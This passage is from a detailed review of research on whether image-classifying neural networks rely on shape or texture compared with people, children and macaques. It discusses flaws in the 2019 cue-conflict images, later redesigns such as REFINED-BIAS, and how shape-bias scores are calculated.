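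The texture group's results are harder to interpret. Participants may have recognised the elephant skin but been unable to stop themselves from answering "cat", which would mean that shape overrode a texture they could identify. Or they may have looked for the texture, failed to identify it in a fifth of a second, and answered with the only category they had recognised. In that case, we can't learn much from the results about which cue people would prefer if they could identify both.

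People can identify most of the source textures in that time, since they named 90% of them correctly when shown the textures alone. But style transfer only approximates those textures and bends them around the contours of another object. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both categories in such images, participants recognised the texture far less often than the shape.

Cutler and colleagues found a similar gap with images made in a different way. They rendered 100 three-dimensional computer models from ten categories, such as fish, mug and helmet, and covered each with a texture from another category. The background was black, so the texture appeared only on the object. In the condition without shading, which was the closest to a plain filled outline, 125 students identified the shape in 87% of trials when told to go by shape, and the texture in 56% when told to go by texture.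 Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The students also took longer to answer when going by texture.

The students always did the shape trials first. They may have carried a habit of looking for shapes into the texture trials, though by then they had also practiced with the response keys for 160 trials. Neither effect seems likely to account for a 31-point gap. People are better at identifying the shape than the texture in images of this kind.

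The human score of 95.9% thus reflects both preference and ability, in proportions that the experiment cannot determine. Because of how the source images were selected, the networks' scores have the same ambiguity in reverse. People and networks still differ in which cue decides their answers on these images, but this difference does not show that either group perceived both cues equally well.

How specific the categories are may also matter. Cutler and colleagues point out that people rely mainly on shape to tell broad categories apart, such as a bear from a chair, but pay more attention to texture for finer distinctions within a category. The participants had to make only broad distinctions, while the networks had also learned fine ones, such as between a silky terrier and a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which have similar shapes. This may explain part of the difference in shape bias, and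 people choosing among a hundred breeds of dog might well give more texture answers.

### The icons on the response screen

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the 16 icons people chose from, which the networks never saw, nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure which cue to go by. The icons were simple pictures that showed each object's overall outline. Someone hesitating between "cat" and "elephant" would therefore see an outline that matched the cat shape they remembered, but nothing that resembled the elephant skin.

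The results from the group with the shape instruction cannot rule out this objection. That group gave the same answers as the neutral group, which is what would be expected if the icons had turned the neutral question into a question about shape.

The group told to use texture is more useful because its members had no reason to be unsure which cue to use. They still gave many shape answers, so the icons cannot have worked only by swaying people who were undecided about the task. But this group used the same icons, which could have interfered in another way. To report elephant skin, a participant had to think of an elephant and then find its outline among 15 others, one of which matched the cat just seen.

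The experiment with textures alone gives some idea of how hard that step is. Those participants also had to match a surface to an icon, and they did so correctly in 90% of trials. Their median reaction time was 769 milliseconds, compared with 772 for ordinary photographs of objects. If matching a texture to an outline were difficult, the textures should have taken longer. The comparison is limited because each group had only five participants and only 15 of the 48 textures came from animals. Many of the others showed rows of bottles, clocks or similar objects, whose individual outlines could match an icon.

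Practice should also have weakened the effect. After 320 trials with the same grid, participants probably knew roughly where each category was, and could treat the icons as labelled buttons instead of searching for a matching shape. It is unknown how far they did so within a second and a half.

Students in the experiment by Cutler and colleagues answered by pressing keys instead of choosing icons, and they were still much better at identifying shapes than textures. The shape advantage therefore doesn't depend on having icons. However, those students were following instructions, and the objection is about what people do when they are free to choose.

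On this evidence, the icons may have raised the human score somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain why people favoured shape and networks favoured texture. It would be easy to test this directly by using the same conflict images and neutral instruction but replacing the icons with written words. Burgert and colleagues used an alphabetical grid of words in their own experiment, but they showed photographs with one cue suppressed, not conflict images.

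### Children and macaques

Adults' preference for shape could develop late, through decades of practice at recognising things. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, and three adults. They used 240 of the 2019 conflict images, 15 per category, and mixed in 160 ordinary photographs to keep the task intuitive.

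The procedure was adapted for young children. Each child chose a character, such as a detective or a safari guide, who needed training in recognising things quickly. The experimenter explained the odd pictures by saying that someone had left them in the sun and some had stuck together. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise. The children then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. They were told to be quick but had no time limit, and they could stop after any block of 20 images.

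In the journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, shape bias across age groups ranged from about 88%, in the youngest group (aged 4 to 6), to about 97%. The researchers found no sign that children switch strategies as they grow up. None of the five networks they tested, including one trained on 3.6 billion images, had a shape bias comparable to that of people.

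This test had no time limit, so it usefully adds to the 2019 experiment by showing that shape answers do not depend on having to click within 1,500 milliseconds. It does not address the icon objection, since the printed sheet had icons of the same kind. A 4-year-old has also had less practice with such a sheet than the adults had with their response screen, and may have relied more on what the icons looked like.

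The youngest children's scores count only the answers that matched the shape or the texture, and these children knew some categories better than others. In the study's other experiments, 4- to 6-year-olds recognised 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults. They were nearly as good as adults at categories they knew, such as cars and airplanes. A child who doesn't recognise clocks will rarely answer "clock" for either the shape or the texture, so this need not distort the measured bias, but it leaves fewer answers to calculate it from.

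The study also does not show when the preference begins. The paper acknowledges that 4-year-olds are already quite old for research on child development. By that age, as the experiments with invented words showed, children have been extending names by shape for some time. But the study does make it implausible that people need anything like the number of images in the largest training sets to develop a strong shape bias.

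Monkeys have given a less uniform result. In a conference abstract, *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) report training two rhesus macaques to choose between two objects, using photographs from ten categories. They then tested the animals on the 2019 images. When shape and texture came from the same category, the macaques were right in 80% to 89% of trials, depending on the shape. When the categories differed, accuracy for shape varied widely with the combination, and was only 14% for elephant shapes with chair texture.

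A monkey guessing between two options would be right half the time. At 14%, the animals must have been systematically choosing the other option, so the texture did more than make the elephant hard to see. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques use shape or texture depending on the context, and that they rely on shape less robustly than people do. They also compared the animals' mistakes with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area critical for recognising objects, and found a significant but moderate agreement of 0.36. Texture may therefore already influence activity in that area before the animal decides how to respond.

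This is early evidence from two animals, and the elephant with chair texture is an extreme case. Still, macaques have eyes and a visual cortex much like ours, and they live among solid objects they can see from all sides and pick up. If they prefer shape less strongly than people do, a similar visual system and experience with solid objects are not enough to produce the human result. The macaques had learned the ten categories from photographs, in which shape and texture agree, so either cue can lead to the right answer. Networks trained on ImageNet are in much the same situation, whereas the people in the 2019 experiment had known cats and elephants since childhood.

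## Flaws found in the images, and attempts to repair them

Nearly all the results so far, from adults, children, macaques and networks, come from the same set of conflict images, so a flaw in the images could affect all of those results. Critics have pointed out several flaws, but much of their criticism rests on examples, which can show that a flaw exists but not how much it changes the answers. To measure that effect, researchers had to make new images without the flaw and repeat the test.

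### Contours and colour in the texture cue

Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs and also show an airplane with the texture of clocks. Both textures come from pictures of many objects side by side, so they contain pieces of contour and colour. A network that labels the airplane "clock" may be responding to a round dial, which is a local shape.

If this happens often, networks look more dependent on texture than they are. The problem should be worst for man-made objects and slight for animals. The cat with elephant skin, for instance, has no recognisable elephant parts. A simple check would be to compare the two groups. If networks gave the texture answer as often for elephant skin as for clocks, leaked contours could not be the main cause of the texture answers. Colour leaks from animal textures too, and converting the conflict images to greyscale would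 be an easy way to measure its effect.

Kim and colleagues looked for leakage statistically. For each category, they measured how often 20 networks trained on ImageNet named the shape of a conflict image, its texture, a plain silhouette and an edge image. They then compared the order of the categories on each measure using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the shape cue in a conflict image is the shape of the whole object, categories that are easy to recognise from silhouettes should also be easy to recognise from the shape cue. But the order for the shape cue resembled the order for edge images, not silhouettes. The order for the texture cue also somewhat resembled the orders for pure shape images, which is hard to explain if the textures contain no shape.

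The silhouette result only partly undermines the 2019 experiment, because Geirhos and colleagues define shape to include inner contours, which appear in edge images but not in silhouettes. It does mean that a shape answer is poor evidence that a network used the object's global shape. The texture result is a more serious problem, but a correlation across 16 categories can have other causes. For example, a network that tends to answer "clock" whenever an image is unclear will do well on clocks in every kind of image.

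### Texture in the background

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the elephant skin covers far more of the image than the cat does. Burgert and colleagues argue that this gives the texture category an unfair advantage, because CNNs combine local evidence from all over the image.

In ResNet-50, for example, the last step before the class scores is an average over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. If the cat takes up 15 of these 49 positions, its contours appear in at most 15, while the elephant skin appears in all 49. If the other 34 positions were white, the average would contain less than a third as much elephant skin but about the same amount of the cat's contours. This is a simplification, because each position in such a late layer draws on a large part of the image.

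Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, though, because AlexNet and VGG-16 do not average over the image in this way. Their final layers have separate weights for each position, yet VGG-16 gave the largest share of texture answers of the four networks.

People saw the same backgrounds and still named the shape. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from its background. That would be a real difference between people and networks, but a network could have this trouble without preferring an object's texture to its shape.

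### Images in which one cue hides the other

Style transfer does not guarantee that the two cues are equally strong, and in the worst images one of them disappears. Kim and colleagues show an image of a bear with clock texture in which the bear is no longer visible.

The 22 people whom they asked to name both categories had seen three ordinary pictures from each category beforehand, yet they recognised the texture only 42% of the time, against 78% for the shape. Kim and colleagues also calculated how far these participants agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

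$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is how often two participants give the same label to the same image, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 labels equally often, chance agreement would be 1 in 16, and two participants would have given the same shape label about 74% of the time and the same texture label about 34% of the time.

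Even 34% agreement is more than the roughly 20% expected if each person had a 42% chance of being right about every image and made mistakes at random. So either some textures were much easier than others, or people tended to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues do report that only a few texture categories were highly recognisable and that some were consistently difficult.

The networks showed the opposite imbalance. When Kim and colleagues limited the choice to the test's own categories, CNNs trained on ImageNet named the shape in 20% of the images on average and the texture in 30%. No single mixture of the two cues could therefore be balanced for both people and networks. Strengthening the textures until people could name them as often as the shapes would probably lead the networks to give even more texture answers. The imbalance for people may help explain why they favour shape, but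 it cannot explain why networks favour texture.

Images like the invisible bear are a separate problem, because nobody can classify them by shape. An experimenter could keep only the images in which most people can name both cues, but so many of the textures are hard to recognise that the remaining set would be small and consist largely of the few easy ones.

The set also has only three textures per category. Kim and colleagues add that the sources differ in resolution, which makes some patterns coarser than others for reasons unrelated to the category. Both flaws make the results less certain without clearly favouring either cue.

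### Silhouettes filled with texture

Geirhos and colleagues had already checked whether the difference between people and networks was an artefact of style transfer. They used the filled silhouettes, in which the texture stops at the object's outline and the rest of the image is white. They rotated each of the 48 textures by ten angles to get 480, but this added no new surfaces. Thirty-two people each judged 160 images, with the same neutral instruction as in the main experiment, and no one saw the same silhouette twice.

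People again showed a shape bias, and the CNNs still favoured texture, but less strongly than on the style-transfer images. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet still gave more shape answers than the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues consider these results "much more difficult to interpret" because the images do not separate shape and texture cleanly. For example, a cat silhouette filled with a bottle texture can contain entire bottles.

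The texture bias became weaker, although the lack of inner contours in these images should have strengthened it. The networks had recognised only about half of the plain black silhouettes, which also lack them. The white background is the obvious explanation for the extra shape answers. Rotation may also have contributed, since a network that has learned mostly from upright bottles may do worse on tilted ones. The control supports the direction of the 2019 result for both people and networks, but the size of the networks' bias evidently depends on how the images are made.

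### Fading out the background

Tartaglini and colleagues changed only the background of the style-transfer images. They used the silhouettes as masks to lay white over everything outside the object, and raised the white's opacity in equal steps. This gave six versions of each image, from the original to one with a plain white background. The object stayed the same, including the inner contours that style transfer had preserved.

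They also replaced the naming task with a version of the children's "dax" task, much as Ritter and colleagues had done for shape and colour. Each trial used three pictures. If the first was a cat with elephant texture, the second showed the same cat with another texture and the third had the same elephant texture on another object. The researchers treated the activity just before the output layer as a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

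$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity of lists *a* and *b* is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions, whatever their overall size. If the first picture was more similar to the one with the same shape, the trial counted as a shape choice, and otherwise as a texture choice. The researchers included every trial, so chance was 50%. They ran 28 trials for each of the 1,200 conflict images so that sources that recurred often would not dominate the result. They did this three times and averaged the scores.

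With the original backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape in only 2% of trials. This is far below its 22% in the naming test, probably because two pictures with the same texture resemble each other across the whole frame. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded, and ResNet-50 ended up slightly above 50%.

Other networks changed more. Tartaglini and colleagues tested two vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another instead of applying CNN filters. One was trained on ImageNet and the other, CLIP, on 400 million captioned images. They also tested a CNN trained on video from a camera on a young child's head. On white backgrounds, all three made shape choices in 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, with the DINO method, reached nearly 100%.

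These percentages should be treated with some caution, because an untrained ResNet-50 with random filters also strongly favoured shape, even though it cannot recognise any objects. The pictures with matching shapes came from the same photograph, with the object in the same place, so on a white background they were identical everywhere outside the object. A network could match them by this overlap alone.

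Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and put them in random places. All the networks still made more shape choices than texture choices at every size, so overlap is not the only reason for the result. With the objects centred, the networks made shape choices in 90–100% of trials when the objects were a fifth of their original size, but in 60–100% at full size, where ResNet-50 was lowest. The difference between sizes may be because larger objects show more of their texture.

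Even when it was placed at random, the matching shape was an exact copy of the first one. Recognising a copy is easier than recognising a different cat, and neither task requires the network to name anything. Tartaglini and colleagues partly address this in a footnote. They repeated the background experiment using the 2019 naming procedure on the networks trained with labels and found "a very similar pattern", but they give no figures.

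Their last experiment most closely resembled the tests with children. It combined 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 photographed textures on a white background. Most networks made fewer shape choices as the objects grew, and some favoured texture at the largest sizes. When the objects were placed randomly, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed near 50% shape choices, so overlap no longer gave it an advantage. The trained ResNet-50 made more shape choices than the untrained one. Training on ImageNet seems to increase a network's sensitivity to shape, even for unfamiliar shapes, though not enough to make the network favour shape in every condition.

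In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, giving 86 networks the conflict images with and without texture in the background. They used a shape-bias score corrected for how accurately each network recognises shape. Removing the background texture raised scores consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one other networks had gained from training on stylised images.

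Doshi and colleagues seem right to conclude that the score cannot be a pure measure of how well a network represents shape, since it rises when nothing in the network has changed. Their description of the shape information as intact in both versions is more doubtful. A white background removes texture that competes with the object, but it also makes the object's outline much easier to see, because elephant skin no longer continues on both sides of it. Filling the background with a pattern that belongs to none of the categories could separate these effects. The outline would stay somewhat hidden, but the background would no longer support the texture answer.

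Whichever effect is larger, ResNet-50 lost its strong preference for texture when the background was clear, and favoured neither cue by much. People probably still favour shape more than ResNet-50 does, since they gave 95.9% shape answers even when texture covered the whole image. Tartaglini and colleagues tested no people on their images, so the size of this difference is unknown.

Kim and colleagues tested the Tartaglini images and consider them inadequate. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained in ways that should increase the use of shape, and found no significant change in preference on these images. But the group whose training promoted shape most directly contained only three networks, too few for a non-significant result (p = 0.196) to mean much. Kim and colleagues also object that filling silhouettes with texture neglects local shape. That is true of the unfamiliar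 shapes, but the pictures with faded backgrounds kept their inner contours.

### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues went further and separated the cues. In their set, REFINED-BIAS, some images show only shape and others show only texture. The set has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 categories based on ImageNet classes. Ten categories, including clock, hourglass and iPod, provide the shapes, and the other ten, including strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, provide the textures.

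To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background. It blurs the inside of the object to weaken the surface pattern, then extracts the remaining contours and draws them in white on black. An iPod therefore keeps its screen and buttons as well as its rectangular outline. To make a texture image, the program cuts patches of four different sizes from inside the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranges them. This breaks up the object's parts but leaves its surface pattern at full resolution. The researchers then inspected the images and removed poor ones, but got the same main results without this step.

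A BagNet that combines evidence from patches of only 9 by 9 pixels should recognise textures but not shapes, so it can be used to check whether the images separate the two. On the REFINED-BIAS score, which is higher when the correct class ranks higher among the network's answers, it got 0.72 for texture and 0.05 for shape. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some impression of shape may remain in the texture images, but such a network evidently cannot use most of the shape information.

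The new images are also much easier for people. In a survey, 66 participants identified shapes with 99% accuracy and textures with 87%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.98 and 0.80, respectively. The shape questions came first, but this practice does not seem to have helped much with the textures. Eleven people who answered in the opposite order scored 91% on texture and 96% on shape.

CNNs were also more accurate on the new images. When they could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture, compared with 4% and 21% on the 2019 images. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the new images are less unfamiliar to networks. Some of the improvement must come from the choice of categories, though, because a strawberry's surface identifies it far better than a boat's does, no matter how the image is made.

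*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) takes a similar approach. It extracts shape with edge-enhancing diffusion, which smooths surfaces while keeping edges sharp, and extracts texture with a separate method. The researchers chose the texture method after comparing many candidates, and also tried new ways of making conflict images. Among other things, they compared how closely the candidates' scores followed the original cue-conflict scores. If this comparison influenced their choice, agreement with the 2019 test would be weak confirmation of that test.

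### What is lost without a conflict

REFINED-BIAS tests shape and texture in separate images, so neither cue can hide the other, but its results don't show which cue a network follows when the two conflict. For example, two networks could each recognise 80% of the shape images and 80% of the texture images. Their results would be identical even if, when the cues disagreed, one always followed shape and the other always followed texture.

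Kim and colleagues maintain that their set still measures preference, and does so more precisely, because the result no longer depends on whether a network failed to recognise the competing cue. Such failures do complicate the 2019 score, but their images no longer put the two cues in competition. Comparing accuracy on two sets of images shows which cue a network can use better on its own. That is useful to know and may often predict which cue wins, but the prediction has to be tested with images that contain both.

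White contours on black look no more like photographs than the edge images of 2019 did, so the new images are also unfamiliar to classifiers. ResNet-50 does much better on them than on the edge images, but it may still misclassify some because they are unfamiliar.

Choosing categories with one dominant cue makes the comparison depend on how hard the experimenters made each half, since the shapes and textures come from different categories. If the textures were less distinctive than strawberry and cheetah, the same network would appear to rely more on shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores almost the same on both halves, 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it can use both kinds of cue when they are distinctive. The similar scores don't show that it relies on both equally, because the two halves may not be equally hard for a network.

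Kim and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the categories matter. With their chosen categories, the three networks whose training promoted shape differed significantly from the ordinary ResNet-50 (p = 0.018), but with less distinctive categories they did not (p = 0.919). They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. However, this also suggests that their findings may not extend to objects without a dominant cue, which include many everyday objects. A cat, for example, has both a characteristic outline and characteristic fur, and the dispute was about which of them a network uses when it could use either.

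REFINED-BIAS therefore leaves the central claim from 2019 mostly intact. People sometimes go further and claim that CNNs trained on ImageNet cannot recognise objects from contours, and REFINED-BIAS is evidence against that.

Some researchers have kept the cue conflict and simplified the images instead. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from differences in method, and that CNNs remain fundamentally biased towards texture. The abstract of the underlying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that in experiments with minimal, tightly controlled images, standard CNNs consistently favoured texture over global shape when the two conflicted, even though the shape was plainly available. According to the abstract, evidence of shape bias usually reflects the use of local fragments.

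This is compatible with the near-even result for ResNet-50 on white backgrounds. The objects in those pictures had inner contours as well as outlines, so a network could have recognized them by a part such as an ear or a wheel. If so, clearing the background mainly increased the influence of local shape relative to texture, and the 2019 conclusion about global shape could still hold.

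## How the shape-bias score is calculated and what it leaves out

The test's result depends on how an experimenter turns a network's output into a score as well as on the images, so better images would not settle every dispute about the test. ResNet-50 produces 1,000 percentages for each of the 1,200 conflict images, and the experimenter reduces them to a single published number.

### From 1,000 classes to 16 categories

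Geirhos and colleagues matched ImageNet's classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into broader and narrower kinds. Many classes, such as indri, fit none of the categories, and the scoring program ignores them however high a percentage the classifier gives them.

For the cat with elephant skin, this step removes the 26.4% for indri. The 63.9% for Indian elephant counts towards "elephant", and the 9.6% for black swan counts towards "bird". All the kinds of cat together have at most about 0.1%. "Elephant" scores highest, so the test records a texture answer.

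The program also needs a rule for combining the classes within a category. The usual rule for these images is to average the classes' percentages, but Hermann and colleagues added them up. This can change the answer because some categories contain more classes than others. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but only a few kinds of elephant. Suppose 100 dog classes get 0.5% each and two elephant classes get 5% each. Adding gives 50% for dogs and 10% for elephants, so the answer is "dog", while averaging gives 0.5% for dogs and 5% for elephants, so the answer is "elephant".

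There is a good argument for averaging. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs for every class, so about a tenth of its photographs show dogs, and a network that is unsure does well to lean towards "dog". In the conflict images all 16 categories are equally common, and that lean is no longer justified. Let $p_c$ be the network's percentage for class *c*, and let category *C* contain $n_C$ classes. If the classes were equally common in training, Bayes' rule makes $p_c$ proportional to the probability of seeing this image given class *c*. Now make the categories equally common instead, and the classes within each category too. Each class in *C* then has a prior probability of $1/(16\,n_C)$, and the probability of the whole category is proportional to

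$$\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{c \in C} p_c$$

which is the average. The derivation assumes that the network's percentages are accurate probabilities, which is doubtful for pictures this odd.

The choice of rule seems to matter little for the overall score. The images contain as many dog shapes as dog textures, so a rule that favours dogs adds both shape answers and texture answers. Hermann and colleagues, who added the class probabilities, tested ready-made PyTorch networks and got a shape bias of 26.9% for AlexNet, 10% for VGG-16 and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues had reported 25.3%, 9.2% and 22.1% for PyTorch versions. Hermann and colleagues attributed the small differences to random starting values, though the different rules could also have contributed.

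The copy of a network that an experimenter downloads matters much more. The AlexNet and VGG-16 in the 2019 study came from a different library, Caffe, and scored 42.9% and 17.2% respectively. A score for "AlexNet" therefore describes one trained copy rather than the design in general.

### The calculation for ResNet-50

Shape match is the share of all conflict images for which the network names the shape category, and texture match is the share for which it names the texture category. For their standard ResNet-50, Hermann and colleagues report a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%. Together these make 60.1%, so

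$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} = \frac{11.7}{60.1} = 19.5\%$$

In numbers of images, that is about 140 shape answers, 581 texture answers and 479 answers that match neither cue. The 479 drop out of the calculation. They make up 39.9% of the set, and the proportion is similar for the other networks that Hermann and colleagues trained in the standard way:

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias |
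|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |

Different networks fail on different images, so two scores are rarely based on the same set. Leaving out the failures also shrinks the sample. ResNet-50 gave 721 usable answers, which puts the margin of error at about 3 percentage points either way. The true margin is somewhat larger because the same photographs and textures recur across images, so a difference of two or three points between networks means very little.

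A score of 50% is ambiguous. A network that recognises both cues and follows each half the time can get this score, but a network that guesses at random will also score about 50%, because it picks the shape and the texture equally often (each in about 6% of images). A network that answers "clock" to every image will score about 50% too, because clocks supply the shape in as many images as they supply the texture.

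### Equal scores from unequal networks

Kim and colleagues object that the ratio does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network with a shape match of 8% and a texture match of 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network with a shape match of 80% and a texture match of 20%. The first network named neither cue in nine images out of ten, while the second named one of the two in every image.

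The score depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so halving the texture answers raises it as much as doubling the shape answers. An engineer who sees the score rise may conclude that the network has become better at using shape when it has only become worse at using texture.

In an experiment by Hermann and colleagues, edge filtering raised a network's shape bias mainly by reducing its texture matches. They trained one ResNet-50 with edge-emphasising Sobel filtering on about half of the training images, and another with distorted colours. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8% with edge filtering and 25.8% with colour distortion. With colour distortion, shape match rose from 11.7% to 15.3% and texture match fell from 48.4% to 44.2%. With edge filtering, shape match rose only to 12.8%, while texture match fell to 38.9%. The edge-filtered network would have scored 23.1%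 even if its shape match had not changed. Its share of answers that matched neither cue rose to 48.3%.

The human score has the same limitation. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of the ten people whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to classify the images by texture. These people named the correct texture category in only 14.2% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing. The human shape bias of 95.9% under neutral instructions was therefore measured on images whose textures people could rarely name even when they tried.

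Reporting shape match and texture match alongside the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues do, resolves much of this objection. But these figures do not measure how well a network can recognise each cue. Each image gets one answer, so a network that recognised both cues perfectly but always chose texture would have a shape match of zero. To test whether it can recognise the shape, researchers have to present the shape without a competing texture.

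### Which labels the network may use

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the labels. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third for an image, its answer is "rabbit". If the scoring program allows only "cat" and "dog", the answer becomes "cat", and the network gets credit for its second choice.

They describe the restricted list as typically containing just the image's shape category and texture category, but the 2019 test does not work that way, and they do not seem to have calculated their score that way either. With only two options, every answer would match one of the cues, so none would be excluded. Their restricted score for ResNet-50 is 22.2%, almost identical to the original test's 22.1%, so they probably used the same 16 categories.

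The effect of restricting the labels on the score is less clear than Kim and colleagues' main figures suggest. With all 1,000 classes available, their CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Shape's share of these averages rises from 4/25, or 16%, to 20/50, or 40%, which would be a very large effect for a change in how answers are counted.

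Their scores for individual networks are inconsistent with this. The 14 CNNs they list average 17% shape bias with all labels and 19% with restricted labels, and ResNet-50 rises from 18% or 19% (they give both figures) to 22%. With restricted labels, 13 of the 14 networks score below 30% and Inception v3 scores 50%. Combining the 14 networks' answers could not produce a ratio of 40%, even if Inception v3 had matched a cue in every image, so the averages of 20% and 30% must come from another filter or calculation. The individual scores are the better guide, and they show that for ordinary CNNs, restricting the labels changes the ratio only slightly, although it changes the share of usable answers considerably.

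The choice of labels can matter more for unusual networks. One ResNet-50, trained to withstand deliberately altered images, had a shape bias of 90% with all labels and 74% with restricted ones. Restricting the labels raised the low scores of the ordinary networks but lowered this one, bringing both closer to 50%. This would be expected if many of the extra answers were near-guesses, because when a network puts 98% of its probability on classes outside the list, the remaining 2% decides its answer.

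Restricting networks to 16 categories makes sense when comparing them with people, because the human participants also had only 16 options. Some participants might have answered "statue" or "rhinoceros" if they could. Giving people 16 choices and networks 1,000 would make the task much harder for the networks. The full list is better for finding out what a network would answer in ordinary use. Researchers could report both results, along with how much of the network's total probability falls within the 16 categories.

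### Scoring by rank

For REFINED-BIAS, their set of separate shape and texture images, Kim and colleagues replaced the count of correct answers with a score based on rank. The network sorts all of ImageNet's classes from most to least likely. If the correct class comes first, the image earns 1; if second, 1/2; if tenth, 1/10. The average over all *N* images for a cue is the network's sensitivity to it:

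$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image *i*. Suppose the correct class ranks first, second and tenth for three shape images. Shape sensitivity is then (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. If the correct class ranks first, fourth and fourth for three texture images, texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50. The network's simple accuracy would be one in three on both sets.

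Kim and colleagues then calculate a shape preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities, which gives 0.53/1.03, or about 52%, in this example. This ratio has the same weakness as the old one, because sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same preference as 0.8 and 0.2. The improvement is that the two sensitivities are also reported separately.

Giving partial credit is sensible, but most of the score still depends on whether the correct class ranks first. Dropping from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while dropping from second to hundredth lowers it by only 0.49. Similar classes can also push the correct one down. A network that ranks leopard and jaguar above cheetah for a patch of cheetah fur scores 1/3, although it has clearly recognised the fur of a big spotted cat. The original test avoids penalising such near misses by grouping classes into broad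 categories.

### Thirty-two ways to train a ResNet-50

To check whether their benchmark gives sensible results, Kim and colleagues compared 32 copies of ResNet-50. One was a baseline, trained with ordinary random cropping. The other 31 fell into five groups:

- Eight learned from photographs that a program had blended together or partly masked.
- Five learned from photographs with distorted textures.
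- Three learned from images with conflicting cues, with training that rewarded the shape answer.
- Three used contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered versions of the same photograph.
- Twelve used adversarial training, in which a program changes each photograph very slightly, in the way most likely to cause a mistake.

Kim and colleagues expected the first four groups to favour shape more than the baseline, and adversarial training to make no difference. The table gives the average shape bias on the 2019 images (with restricted labels) and the average shape preference on the new ones, both calculated from their scores for each network. The p-values are theirs, and a low value means that a difference from the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance.

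| Training | Networks | 2019 images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 22% | 50% |
| Blending or masking | 8 | 20% (p = 0.0003) | 55% (p = 0.002) |
| Distorted textures | 5 | 32% (p = 0.003) | 56% (p = 0.010) |
| Conflicting cues | 3 | 30% (p = 0.181) | 57% (p = 0.018) |
| Contrastive | 3 | 24% (p = 0.684) | 57% (p = 0.009) |
| Adversarial | 12 | 52% (p = 0.00005) | 50% (p = 0.489) |

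The new benchmark matches the expectations in every row, while the old one clearly matches them only for distorted textures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the new benchmark is more reliable, but the individual scores make their case look weaker.

The average score of the three networks trained on conflicting cues rose by 8 points on the old test and 7 on the new one, so the two tests give similar estimates of the effect. The old result was not significant because the three scores were far apart, at 37%, 31% and 23%. The network that scored 23% was switched back to ordinary ImageNet photographs for the last part of its training. This may well have made it rely more on texture again, in which case the old test measured a real difference between the networks.

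The rows for blended images support the objection to ratios better. All eight of these networks scored slightly below the baseline on the old test, which suggests a small shift towards texture. On the new images, they were more sensitive than the baseline to both shape (0.75 to 0.85, up from 0.56) and texture (0.60 to 0.74, up from 0.57). The old ratio did not show that they had become better at recognising both cues.

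The new preference score can mislead in the same way, as the results for the contrastive networks show. One of them, SimCLR v2, had a shape preference of 58%, compared with 50% for the baseline, almost entirely because its texture sensitivity was lower (0.43 compared with 0.57). Its shape sensitivity, 0.59, was barely above the baseline.

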